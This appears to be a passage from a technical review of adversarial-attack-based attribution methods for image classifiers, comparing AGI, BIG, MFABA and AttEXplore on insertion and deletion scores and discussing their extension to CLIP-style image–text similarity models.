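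Etmann and colleagues explain the difference by noting that on ImageNet, the product $x \cdot \nabla s_y$ was negative about as often as it was positive, so the saliency map resembled a negative of the picture about as often as the picture itself. Alignment ignores the sign, so it rises whenever the products become more spread out. The penalty also seems to make the networks more linear, which strengthens the link. They warn against equating alignment with interpretability, because in an image of a white digit on black, the black pixels add nothing to $x \cdot \nabla s_y$, even when the saliency map correctly marks a place where extra white would matter.

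Later work has found the same link with other kinds of network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports more focused saliency maps for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the input does. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites evidence that robust networks tend to have gradients people can recognise, and that training a network to have such gradients can make it more robust. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used saliency maps to imitate attacks during training. This also made networks more robust, and finer maps gave larger gains. These results suggest that attacks and saliency maps share information, although many saliency maps come from the same gradients that attacks follow.

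*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a geometric cause. Its "perceptual manifold" is roughly the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. In ordinary networks this set has far too many dimensions, so it passes close to almost any picture. The set had fewer dimensions in more robust networks. If this is right, an ordinary network's decision boundary is close to a photograph mainly because the network accepts so many images that look like noise to people.

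Gradients can also mislead even when a classifier is robust. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same image-dependent quantity to every class score. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change BIG's maps. The difference $\nabla s_y - \nabla s_j$ stays the same because the added quantity cancels. This is a strong reason to attribute probabilities or score differences, as AGI and MFABA do, instead of a single score, as BIG does.

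### Patterns that people cannot see

The strongest objection to attack-based attribution is that an attack may succeed by changing patterns that no person could recognise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such patterns are a normal part of what classifiers learn. They define a feature as any function of the image, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if no small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation, and non-robust otherwise.

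They tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Run a small targeted attack so that an ordinary network labels the picture "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the attacked picture with the label "cat", and repeat this for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

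With new classes chosen at random, the second network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With new classes assigned by a fixed rule, so that the visible object consistently pointed to the wrong answer, it still reached 43.7%. Training on the original pictures gives 95.3%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

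This result supports the idea that attacks reveal what a classifier relies on. If the perturbations had been meaningless artefacts, a network trained on them could not have learned to recognise ordinary photographs. But a correct map may still be useless to a person. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model depends on non-robust features.

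A map is faithful if it shows what the network used, and legible if a person can make sense of it. Scores based on hand-drawn boxes mostly measure legibility. Adversarial training brings the two closer by producing a different network, whose clear maps explain its own decisions and not those of the ordinary network. The new network is also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Crawford and colleagues' robust network classified 87.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary one.

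A heatmap also shows where a pattern is without showing what it consists of, so it can look easy to interpret even when the pattern isn't. If the heatmap highlights a koala's face, the network may have used the shape of the nose or a faint texture that happens to cover it.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a map of where the attack worked could be both faithful to the classifier and understandable to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are fully useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

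### Blind spots and unusual images

Some attacks exploit no useful pattern at all. Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular trained network. To find them, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and compare the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. A score of 1 means that the output changes as much as it does between two ordinary pictures from the two classes. A score near 0 means that the attack worked only on the original network. They ran 100-step targeted attacks on a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10:

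| Largest change to any value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while the stronger ones mostly use patterns that the copies have learned too. This is a problem for BIG, which looks for the closest adversarial example it can find. Crawford and colleagues estimate that an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet50 must move an image an average Euclidean distance of 0.38 to change real data features. BIG's full search on the same kind of network stopped at less than a third of that distance on average, while PGD alone went slightly beyond 0.38. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks separately, but a better search for the boundary may well produce a worse explanation.

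A user could check a map by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the same ones the network saw in training, to the end point of the attack path, and distrust the map if the original label comes back. Crawford and colleagues applied such changes to adversarial examples. Examples from an ordinary attack of strength 16/255 kept their new label 95.1% of the time, while examples designed to work on only one network returned to their original label 85.7% of the time.

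Even a successful attack that uses real features produces an unusual image. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, computed IG attributions for ordinary and attacked images and blacked out the pixels with the highest attributions. The network's output usually stayed the same for ordinary images but not for attacked ones. They infer that a wrong classification of an attacked image depends on a few highly attributed pixels. Gradients from the end of an attack path may therefore reflect a different kind of classification from that of the original image.

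AGI and MFABA reduce this risk by stopping when the label changes, so most of their gradients come from images that still have the original label. IG has a similar problem, since a photograph dimmed almost to black isn't typical of the training data either. But neither point shows that the network uses the same evidence near the decision boundary as it does for the original photograph, and much of AGI's attribution comes from gradients near the boundary.

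### What would change the answer, and what produced it

Even a perfect attack on a linear model answers only one of the questions a user might have. Suppose a classifier labels an image "koala" when the score $b - 2a - 0.5$ is above zero, and the input is $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which scores 0.5. The smallest Euclidean perturbation that brings the score to zero raises $a$ by 0.2 and lowers $b$ by 0.1. These changes reduce the score by 0.4 and 0.1, which are the credits for $a$ and $b$. But $a$ is zero, so it contributes nothing to the score compared with a black image, and IG with a black baseline gives $a$ a credit of 0 and $b$ a credit of 1.

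The attack measures sensitivity, which is how the answer would respond to changes in the input, while IG with a black baseline measures contribution, which is how much of the score came from what is in the picture. Nielsen and colleagues note that researchers use "contribution", "sensitivity" and "importance" as synonyms, which hides the difference. When Wang and colleagues say that the normal to the boundary is the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier, they assume that an explanation should measure sensitivity.

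Both questions are reasonable. A sensitivity map helps someone who wants to know how a picture of a 7 could become a 9. But if someone suspects that a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, they need to know whether the spoon raised the score, and hiding the spoon tests this more directly than an attack does. The two kinds of map often overlap, because features that produced the answer are usually also good targets for changing it. Adversarial bugs are an exception, since they change the answer without having helped to produce it.

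### When the argument applies

The case for reading an attack as an explanation rests on four conditions:

- **Known classes.** The attack needs a fixed list of answers to tell when it has succeeded, and the list determines which contrast the map shows. A model that scores how well a caption fits an image has no such list.
- **A continuous input.** Attack-path methods need inputs that can change by small amounts, so that the gradient predicts the effect of each step. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but there is no word 1% of the way from "dog" to "cat".
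- **A nearby boundary.** The further the attack travels, the less its gradients need to resemble those at the photograph. But a boundary that is too close may be a blind spot of one network, so the attack should end where other copies of the network would also change their answer.
- **A meaningful alternative.** "Koala and not polecat" is a comparison a person might want explained, while "koala and not toilet tissue" mostly separates an animal from a household object. An untargeted attack takes whichever class is easiest to reach, so the user should at least know which class that was.

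## How well do these methods perform on image classifiers?

On convolutional networks, attack-path methods usually score far above Integrated Gradients on the insertion score, the measure their developers rely on most. The attack-path methods have a smaller lead over methods that need less computation, such as the plain saliency map and Grad-CAM, and on one vision transformer a simple average of gradients scores higher than they do. Most of these figures come from the methods' own developers.

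### How the scores work

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the insertion and deletion scores together with RISE. Both scores require only a ranking of the pixels by attribution, not human labels. For the insertion score, an evaluator starts from a blank image, adds the photograph's pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the probability of the explained class as pixels are added. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the share of pixels added, from 0 to 1. For the deletion score, the evaluator instead starts from the photograph and blanks out pixels in the same order. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

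Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal parts, which a map ranks in the order face, body, ball, grass. The probabilities of "dog" are invented:

| Share of the image added or removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding parts to a blank image | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Removing parts from the photograph | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an insertion score of 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.45) = 0.70 and a deletion score of 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.225. Reversing the map's ranking would swap the two scores.

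A map can do well on one score and badly on the other, because insertion runs the network on only the top-ranked pixels, while deletion runs it on the rest. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, a map that ranks every pixel of one dog first gets a good insertion score but a poor deletion score, because the other dog remains in the image after the first is deleted.

Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Squaring every value in a map of positive attributions wouldn't change either score, so they can't test completeness, which concerns the attributions' sum. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an extension, magnitude-aligned scoring, that also checks whether the size of each attribution matches the feature's importance to the model. Evaluators can track the network's accuracy along the curve as well as the probability of one class, as *SkipPLUS*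 (2024) does.

### AGI and the saliency map

Pan and colleagues tested AGI on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with two convolutional networks, and varied the number of false classes that it attacks:

| Method | InceptionV3 insertion | InceptionV3 deletion | ResNet152 insertion | ResNet152 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
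| AGI, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 5 classes | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| AGI, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI's insertion score is almost twice IG's on both networks. But on InceptionV3, the saliency map, which needs only one gradient, scores higher than AGI run with 10 classes and only 0.024 lower than AGI run with 20. With 20 classes and up to 20 steps for each, AGI computes up to 800 gradients. The extra computation helps more clearly on ResNet152, where AGI scores 0.096 higher than the saliency map.

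IG has the best deletion score on both networks, and AGI's deletion score gets worse as the number of classes grows. Pan and colleagues discount these results because adversarial effects make very low deletion scores less informative. They conclude from the insertion scores that AGI is better at detecting meaningful objects.

### AttEXplore and Grad-CAM

In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues compared eleven methods on three convolutional networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the insertion score, then the deletion score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

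| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.227 / 0.028 | 0.114 / 0.025 | 0.070 / 0.017 |
| Guided IG | 0.258 / 0.024 | 0.131 / 0.018 | 0.086 / 0.014 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.301 / 0.023 | 0.236 / 0.020 | 0.142 / 0.015 |
| BIG | 0.356 / 0.038 | 0.227 / 0.042 | 0.176 / 0.030 |
| Saliency map | 0.397 / 0.042 | 0.256 / 0.048 | 0.209 / 0.032 |
| AGI | 0.424 / 0.044 | 0.380 / 0.047 | 0.259 / 0.032 |
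| Grad-CAM | 0.450 / 0.108 | 0.254 / 0.094 | 0.317 / 0.084 |
| AttEXplore | 0.473 / 0.030 | 0.420 / 0.029 | 0.319 / 0.023 |

AttEXplore has the highest insertion score on all three networks, and it beats AGI on both scores. BIG, the boundary-based version of IG, has a lower insertion score than the plain saliency map on all three networks. Wang and colleagues had found that BIG's maps matched hand-drawn boxes better than AGI's did, so whether BIG or AGI ranks higher depends on the measure.

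Grad-CAM beats AGI on two of the three networks, and on VGG-16 it almost ties with AttEXplore (0.3169 against 0.3186). That gap is too small to mean much. Zhu and colleagues give no error margins, but if the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.1 across pictures, its average over 1,000 pictures would have a standard error of about 0.003, which is larger than the gap.

The ranking on VGG-16 also depends on the amount of noise. AttEXplore beat Grad-CAM only at the highest of the six amounts Zhu and colleagues tried, which is the one they used for the main comparison. At the second-lowest amount, AttEXplore scored 0.3096. The supplement also lists a score of 0.312 for AttEXplore under what appear to be the main comparison's settings, which would put Grad-CAM ahead. However, Grad-CAM's deletion scores are the worst in the table, at two to four times those of most other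 methods.

### What the attack contributes

The supplement to the AttEXplore paper includes tests that change one part of the method at a time. Together they help separate the effect of the attack from that of the altered copies of the image. These insertion scores use a lower noise setting than the main comparison, except for the saliency map, which has no such setting:

| Version | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
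|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.397 | 0.256 | 0.209 |
| AttEXplore without an attack | 0.396 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| AttEXplore with a PGD attack | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.226 |
| One step, 20 altered copies | 0.424 | 0.347 | 0.265 |
| Ten steps, 1 altered copy each | 0.454 | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| Ten steps, 20 altered copies each | 0.464 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Without an attack, AttEXplore scores almost exactly the same as the saliency map. An ordinary PGD attack adds little on Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and somewhat more on ResNet-50. Most of AttEXplore's advantage therefore comes from the altered copies.

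The one-step version averages the gradient over 20 altered copies of the original photograph before the attack moves the image, so it never uses a gradient from an attacked image. It still achieves 40% of the full method's gain over the no-attack version on Inception-v3, 62% on ResNet-50 and 54% on VGG-16. Roughly half of the improvement therefore needs no attack path, though Zhu and colleagues don't point this out.

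The path helps with the rest. Ten steps with one copy each use 10 gradients and score higher than 20 gradients taken at the photograph. They also achieve more than 80% of the gain of the full method, which uses 200 gradients. A user with limited computing power could therefore run a version of AttEXplore that uses far fewer gradients, with little loss on this measure.

### Vision transformers

Zhu and colleagues extended the comparison to five networks in the AttEXplore++ paper, again with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Two of the networks, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, are vision transformers. These are the insertion scores of nine of the twelve methods:

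| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.227 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 0.530 | 0.346 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.542 | 0.335 |
| Saliency map | 0.198 | 0.123 | 0.078 | 0.481 | 0.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.293 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.643 | 0.428 |
| BIG | 0.357 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.527 | 0.422 |
| MFABA | 0.396 | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.420 | 0.365 |
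| AGI | 0.423 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.608 | 0.425 |
| AttEXplore | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.303 | 0.588 | 0.472 |
| AttEXplore++ | 0.534 | 0.438 | 0.349 | 0.637 | 0.498 |

AGI, AttEXplore and AttEXplore++ lead by a wide margin on the three convolutional networks, though the comparison leaves out Grad-CAM. On the transformers, SmoothGrad does about as well as AGI or better. It has the best insertion score on MaxViT-T, which contradicts the paper's claim that AttEXplore++ is superior on every model. Its deletion score there is also better than AttEXplore++'s (0.112 against 0.175). MFABA comes last of the twelve methods on MaxViT-T, 0.11 behind even IG. Among the transformers, the attack-based methods do best on ViT-B/16, where AttEXplore++ leads SmoothGrad by 0.07.

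Scores on different networks aren't comparable, because they depend on how confident a network is and how well it classifies images with missing pixels. IG's score, for example, rises from 0.227 on Inception-v3 to 0.530 on MaxViT-T. MaxViT-T may recognise objects from fewer pixels, which would make it harder for any map to score much better than the others.

AttEXplore++ also had an advantage that the competing methods lacked, because Zhu and colleagues chose its attack separately for each network, apparently using the same images as for the reported scores. The choice matters most on the transformers, where neither GRA nor MIG gives strong results on both MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. With GRA, AttEXplore++ scores 0.636 on MaxViT-T but only 0.410 on ViT-B/16, below SmoothGrad, AGI, BIG and the original AttEXplore. With MIG, it scores 0.498 on ViT-B/16, but its 0.525 on MaxViT-T is slightly below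 IG.

Although AttEXplore++ gains in insertion, its deletion score is worse than AttEXplore's on all five networks. Either Guided IG or SmoothGrad has the best deletion score on each network. Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the primary measure, citing the adversarial effects that Petsiuk and colleagues described. The attack-based methods would look much less dominant if the two scores had equal weight.

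### Three scores for one saliency map

The saliency map's insertion score on Inception-v3 is 0.537 in the AGI paper, 0.397 in the AttEXplore paper and 0.198 in the AttEXplore++ paper. None of them explains the difference. Comparing other methods across the same papers suggests that the two drops have different causes:

| Insertion score on Inception-v3 | AGI paper | AttEXplore paper | AttEXplore++ paper |
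|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.397 | 0.198 |
| IG | 0.294 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.424 | 0.423 |

All three methods score about a quarter lower in the second paper than in the first, so the difference probably comes from the test itself. The two teams may have used different pictures, network weights or starting images. Petsiuk and colleagues' original insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, whereas Pan and colleagues describe starting from a blank image. A blurred start would usually give higher scores, but Pan and colleagues don't say whether their software follows their description.

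The saliency map's score halves from the second paper to the third, while the scores of IG and AGI stay the same. This suggests that Zhu and colleagues changed how they computed the saliency map, most likely in how they treated the sign of the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map ignores the sign. If an evaluator keeps it, a pixel with a large negative gradient goes to the bottom of the ranking, even if it is in the middle of the object.

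The other figures fit this explanation. The smooth version of MFABA rarely gives negative values, and its scores on the three convolutional networks (0.396, 0.258 and 0.215) almost match the older saliency map's (0.397, 0.256 and 0.209). The newer saliency map's scores (0.198, 0.123 and 0.078) are close to those of IG, which keeps the signs of its attributions. On ViT-B/16, nearly every method, including the saliency map, has the same score in both papers to three decimal places, so Zhu and colleagues probably reused those figures.

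If the explanation is correct, MFABA's apparent two-to-one lead over the saliency map in the AttEXplore++ paper comes from a change in the comparison, and some of the other leads on convolutional networks are also in doubt. AttEXplore never gives negative values, whereas IG and Guided IG do, so part of its advantage may come from ignoring the sign rather than from following an attack. Ranking IG's attributions by absolute value would be a very easy way to test this. On MaxViT-T, the saliency map and IG both beat MFABA, so ignoring the sign may be less useful on that transformer.

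### Results from a second team

Yavari and colleagues provide the main outside check on these results. They ran AGI and AttEXplore on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to compare them with their own frequency-aware method, FAMPE. The table compares their insertion scores with those of AttEXplore's developers, whose MaxViT-T figures come from the AttEXplore++ paper:

| Network | AGI, Zhu's team | AttEXplore, Zhu's team | AGI, Yavari's team | AttEXplore, Yavari's team |
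|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.424 | 0.473 | 0.414 | 0.424 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.380 | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 |
| VGG-16 | 0.259 | 0.319 | 0.294 | 0.288 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

AttEXplore loses most of its advantage over AGI, staying slightly ahead on Inception-v3 but falling slightly behind on the other three networks. Both methods keep much more of their advantage over IG, which scored only 0.168 on Inception-v3 and 0.304 on MaxViT-T in the same tests.

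The deletion scores differ even more. In Yavari and colleagues' tests, AttEXplore scores 0.100, 0.126 and 0.096 on the three convolutional networks, three to four times as high as in its developers' tests. AGI's scores rose much less. Yavari and colleagues worked in TensorFlow and may have reimplemented AttEXplore, so a difference in software could have put it at a disadvantage.

The results for FAMPE need the same caution as those for AttEXplore++. FAMPE's reported insertion scores beat AttEXplore's on all four networks, by 0.041 to 0.109, but they use the best of 11 settings for each image. With its best single setting for each network, FAMPE still beats AttEXplore on MaxViT-T (0.521 against 0.465) but scores lower than AttEXplore on the three convolutional networks (0.422, 0.325 and 0.280). Yavari and colleagues also left out SmoothGrad, the saliency map and Grad-CAM, which need little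 computation and came closest to the attack-based methods, or beat them, in earlier tests.

Each of these comparisons comes from a team with its own method to promote. Some of the papers also share authors. Zhiyu Zhu, Huaming Chen, Jiayu Zhang and Zhibo Jin co-wrote the MFABA, AttEXplore and AttEXplore++ papers, and Dongxiao Zhu co-wrote the AGI and MFABA papers. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated teams.

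### Speed

In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues measured speed in frames per second, which they defined as the number of pictures divided by the total running time:

| Method | Frames per second |
|---|---|
| AGI | 0.88 |
| Guided IG | 2.28 |
| BIG | 3.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 19.49 |
| IG | 19.75 |
| AttEXplore | 47.28 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the work each method does. AttEXplore needs 200 gradients per picture at its default settings, so 47.28 pictures per second means about 9,500 gradients per second. At that rate, IG would have to take about 480 steps per picture to be as slow as its reported 19.75 pictures per second, but Zhu and colleagues say in the MFABA paper that it usually takes 30 to 200. AGI would explain at least 11 pictures per second at the same rate, rather than the reported 0.88.

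Batching is a likely reason. A graphics processor can compute many gradients at once, and AttEXplore's 20 copies are easy to process together. Frames per second depends heavily on the batch size, which is how many pictures or copies the software sends to the processor at a time. For example, Pan and colleagues report about 15 seconds per picture for AGI on an older graphics card, and say that attacking the false classes in parallel would reduce this to less than one second. Zhu and colleagues don't report the batch size for any method.

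The speed comparison also leaves out the saliency map and Grad-CAM, which each need only one backward pass and would almost certainly have been the fastest. Zhu and colleagues excluded them for being less accurate, but the comparison includes IG, Guided IG, SmoothGrad and BIG, which have lower insertion scores than the saliency map on all three convolutional networks.

MFABA's developers claim it is more than 101 times as fast as the leading alternatives. The number of steps explains part of this. With its usual 3 to 10 steps, MFABA should be between 3 and 67 times as fast as IG with 30 to 200. AGI uses 800 gradients, so MFABA could plausibly be 100 times as fast as AGI without any difference in batching. In the later AttEXplore++ paper, Zhu and colleagues say that MFABA requires more computation and that AttEXplore is too demanding for large datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the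 earlier claims about both methods.

### Sanity checks

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. An edge detector, for example, would outline a koala in a photograph without using any classifier. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this in 2018. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and the second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. If the map stays much the same in either test, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

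Pan and colleagues applied both kinds of test to AGI and to guided backpropagation, an older method that passes only positive gradients back through the network. AGI's map changed substantially in both tests, while guided backpropagation's map hardly changed when the labels were random. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they show only one picture and don't measure how much the maps changed. They also don't say whether they retrained the network on random labels or only asked for an explanation of a different class, which would be an easier test.

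Passing these tests rules out a serious fault but doesn't show that a map is correct. AGI uses only the network's gradients, so changing the weights should change its map, even if the map highlights the wrong pixels. The AttEXplore paper doesn't report this kind of test. For AttEXplore++, Zhu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three random seeds and found that the scores barely changed. This shows that the average scores are repeatable, but not that the maps depend on what the network learned.

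Zhu and colleagues also measured infidelity. They used the attributions to predict how the output would respond to random changes in the pixels. The score is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. On VGG16, AttEXplore scored 0.600, worse than BIG at 0.498 and the saliency map at 0.499, although they claim it is the most faithful method. On Inception-v3, AttEXplore, AGI, BIG and the saliency map all scored between 3.7 and 4.1, while IG scored 66.5.

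The scores may be close because infidelity depends on the size of a map's values. A map of zeros predicts that the output never changes, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. Any map with very small values will score about the same, whichever pixels it highlights. AttEXplore multiplies its gradients by a small step size and IG by the much larger distance from a black image, so the measure may partly reflect this difference in scale.

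### What do insertion and deletion reward?

Like perturbation methods, insertion and deletion have the problem of running the network on images unlike its training data. Pan and colleagues mention adversarial effects only for deletion, but in principle they could also affect insertion, since a few well-placed pixels could raise a class score without looking like the class.

The scores may also favour certain kinds of map regardless of whether they are correct. Suppose one map marks a solid patch over a dog's face and another marks the same number of pixels scattered across the whole dog. Insertion favours the patch, because adding it to a blank image produces a recognisable face, while adding the scattered pixels produces specks. Deletion may favour the scattered map, because removing its pixels can disrupt texture all over the dog, while removing the patch leaves the body intact.

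This would explain much of the pattern in the tables. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs, has high insertion scores but the poorest deletion scores of the methods shown. IG does the reverse. Pan and colleagues observe that IG's high values are scattered thinly while AGI's concentrate on the object, so AGI's higher insertion score may partly reflect denser maps. Blurring IG's maps slightly before ranking the pixels would show how much of the gap comes from density.

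*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* proposes constructing the explanation from perturbation measures such as insertion and deletion. This makes sense if the user wants a high score, but a score that a method optimises is no longer independent evidence of the method's quality. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when developers choose an attack or a frequency setting by its insertion score.

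Retraining can avoid the problem of unfamiliar images. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2019, the evaluator removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because this network was trained on images with blanked pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. A better ranking should produce a larger fall.

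In ROAR retraining tests, Hooker and colleagues found that plain gradients and IG did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, even though plain gradients (the saliency map) do well on insertion in the AGI study. Of the methods they tested, only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, beat the random ranking. Both ignore the sign of the gradient, as AttEXplore does, so AttEXplore might also do well. But the AGI and AttEXplore papers report no retraining tests. Such tests take a lot of computation for these methods, because the evaluator would have to compute a map for every training picture.

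ROAR's own weakness is that it measures a new network instead of the one being explained. If a classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, a correct map ranks the spoon first. After the evaluator removes the spoons and retrains, the new network may learn to recognise the sauce by the jar. Accuracy would then hardly fall, so the correct map would score poorly.

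## What changes when the output is an image–text similarity score?

A similarity score is a single number computed from an image and a text, with no list of classes. An attack can still follow the score's gradient, but it has no wrong class to aim for and no clear point at which to stop. The text adds further problems because it consists of words and because several texts can correctly describe the same image.

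### How CLIP compares an image and a text

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector $u$, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector $v$ with the same number of entries. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

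$$s = \hat u \cdot \hat v = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The hats mark vectors divided by their own length. The encoders exchange no information before this last step, so CLIP is called a dual encoder.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with their texts. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes all $N^2$ similarities. With four pairs there are 16 combinations, of which four are correct. For image $i$, the loss is

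$$-\log \frac{\exp(\kappa\, s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\kappa\, s_{ij})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\kappa$ is a scale that the network learns. A matching term compares each text with all the images. This kind of training is contrastive, because an image only has to fit its own text better than it fits the others in the batch.

CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a snake", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. In retrieval, the system ranks stored images by their similarity to a text, or stored texts by their similarity to an image. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, point out that a dual encoder lets a search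 system compute the stored vectors in advance. The COCO test set has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, so 30,000 encoder runs are enough to score all 125 million pairs.

In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training*, Zheng, Jiang and Deng (2024) distinguish aligned models such as CLIP from fused models such as ViLT, ALBEF and BLIP, which use a further network to process the image and text together. Scoring every COCO test pair with a fused model would take 125 million runs of that network.

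### One score, no classes

For a classifier, a picture of a bear is the input and "bear" is the label. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) explain in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* that CLIP has no label and takes the sentence "This is a picture of a bear" as a second input. The output to explain is therefore the similarity between the image and the sentence.

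AGI depends on the probabilities of all the classes adding up to one. Image–text similarities have no fixed sum, so one can fall without another rising. The similarities of one photograph to "a dog" and "a lawn" can also rise together.

MFABA's stopping rule no longer applies either. MFABA stops when the top class changes, but a single similarity score has no top class. An attack that starts from a similarity of 0.30 could stop at 0.25, at 0.10 or anywhere else, and each end point would give a different map. CLIP's training doesn't supply a threshold, because adding 0.05 to every similarity in a batch multiplies the numerator and denominator in the loss by the same number and leaves the loss unchanged. A similarity of 0.30 can therefore be judged a match or a mismatch only by comparing it with another similarity.

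Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* that adapting the loss functions of AGI and MFABA to models like CLIP is infeasible. Three of them also co-wrote the MFABA and AttEXplore papers and know these methods well, but they give no argument for this claim, and it is too strong. The cosine similarity has a gradient, so an attack can lower it step by step, and the attribution method can add up the credit from each step. The difficulty is justifying the point at which the attack ends.

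Such an attack would also lose negative attributions, as AGI does with two classes, because it follows the same gradient that it uses to compute the attributions. The map could not show which parts of an image lower its similarity to the caption.

SigLIP is a partial exception. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, train a dual encoder to answer a yes-or-no question about each pair separately:

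$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(\kappa s + b)\big)}$$

The learned constant $b$ gives a single pair a decision boundary at $s = -b/\kappa$, where an attack could stop. But the boundary's position probably reflects the imbalance between matching and non-matching pairs in training, as well as how well the text fits. In a batch of 32,000 pairs, each image has one matching text and 31,999 that count as wrong in training. Zhai and colleagues allow for this imbalance by starting $b$ at −10 and $\kappa$ at 10, which puts the boundary at a cosine of 1 before training moves it. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), people who use SigLIP as a classifier usually go back to comparing captions with a softmax.

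### The gradient of the cosine

To attack or explain the image side, hold the text vector $v$ fixed and differentiate $s$ with respect to $u$. The derivative of $u \cdot v$ is $v$, and the derivative of $1/\|u\|$ is $-u/\|u\|^3$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_u s = \frac{v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} - \frac{(u \cdot v)\,u}{\|u\|^3\,\|v\|} = \frac{\hat v - s\,\hat u}{\|u\|}$$

Subtracting $s\,\hat u$ removes the part of $\hat v$ that points along $u$, so the gradient is perpendicular to the image vector. This is expected, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its angle to another. With a plain dot product, the gradient can change both the direction and the length of $u$, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains.

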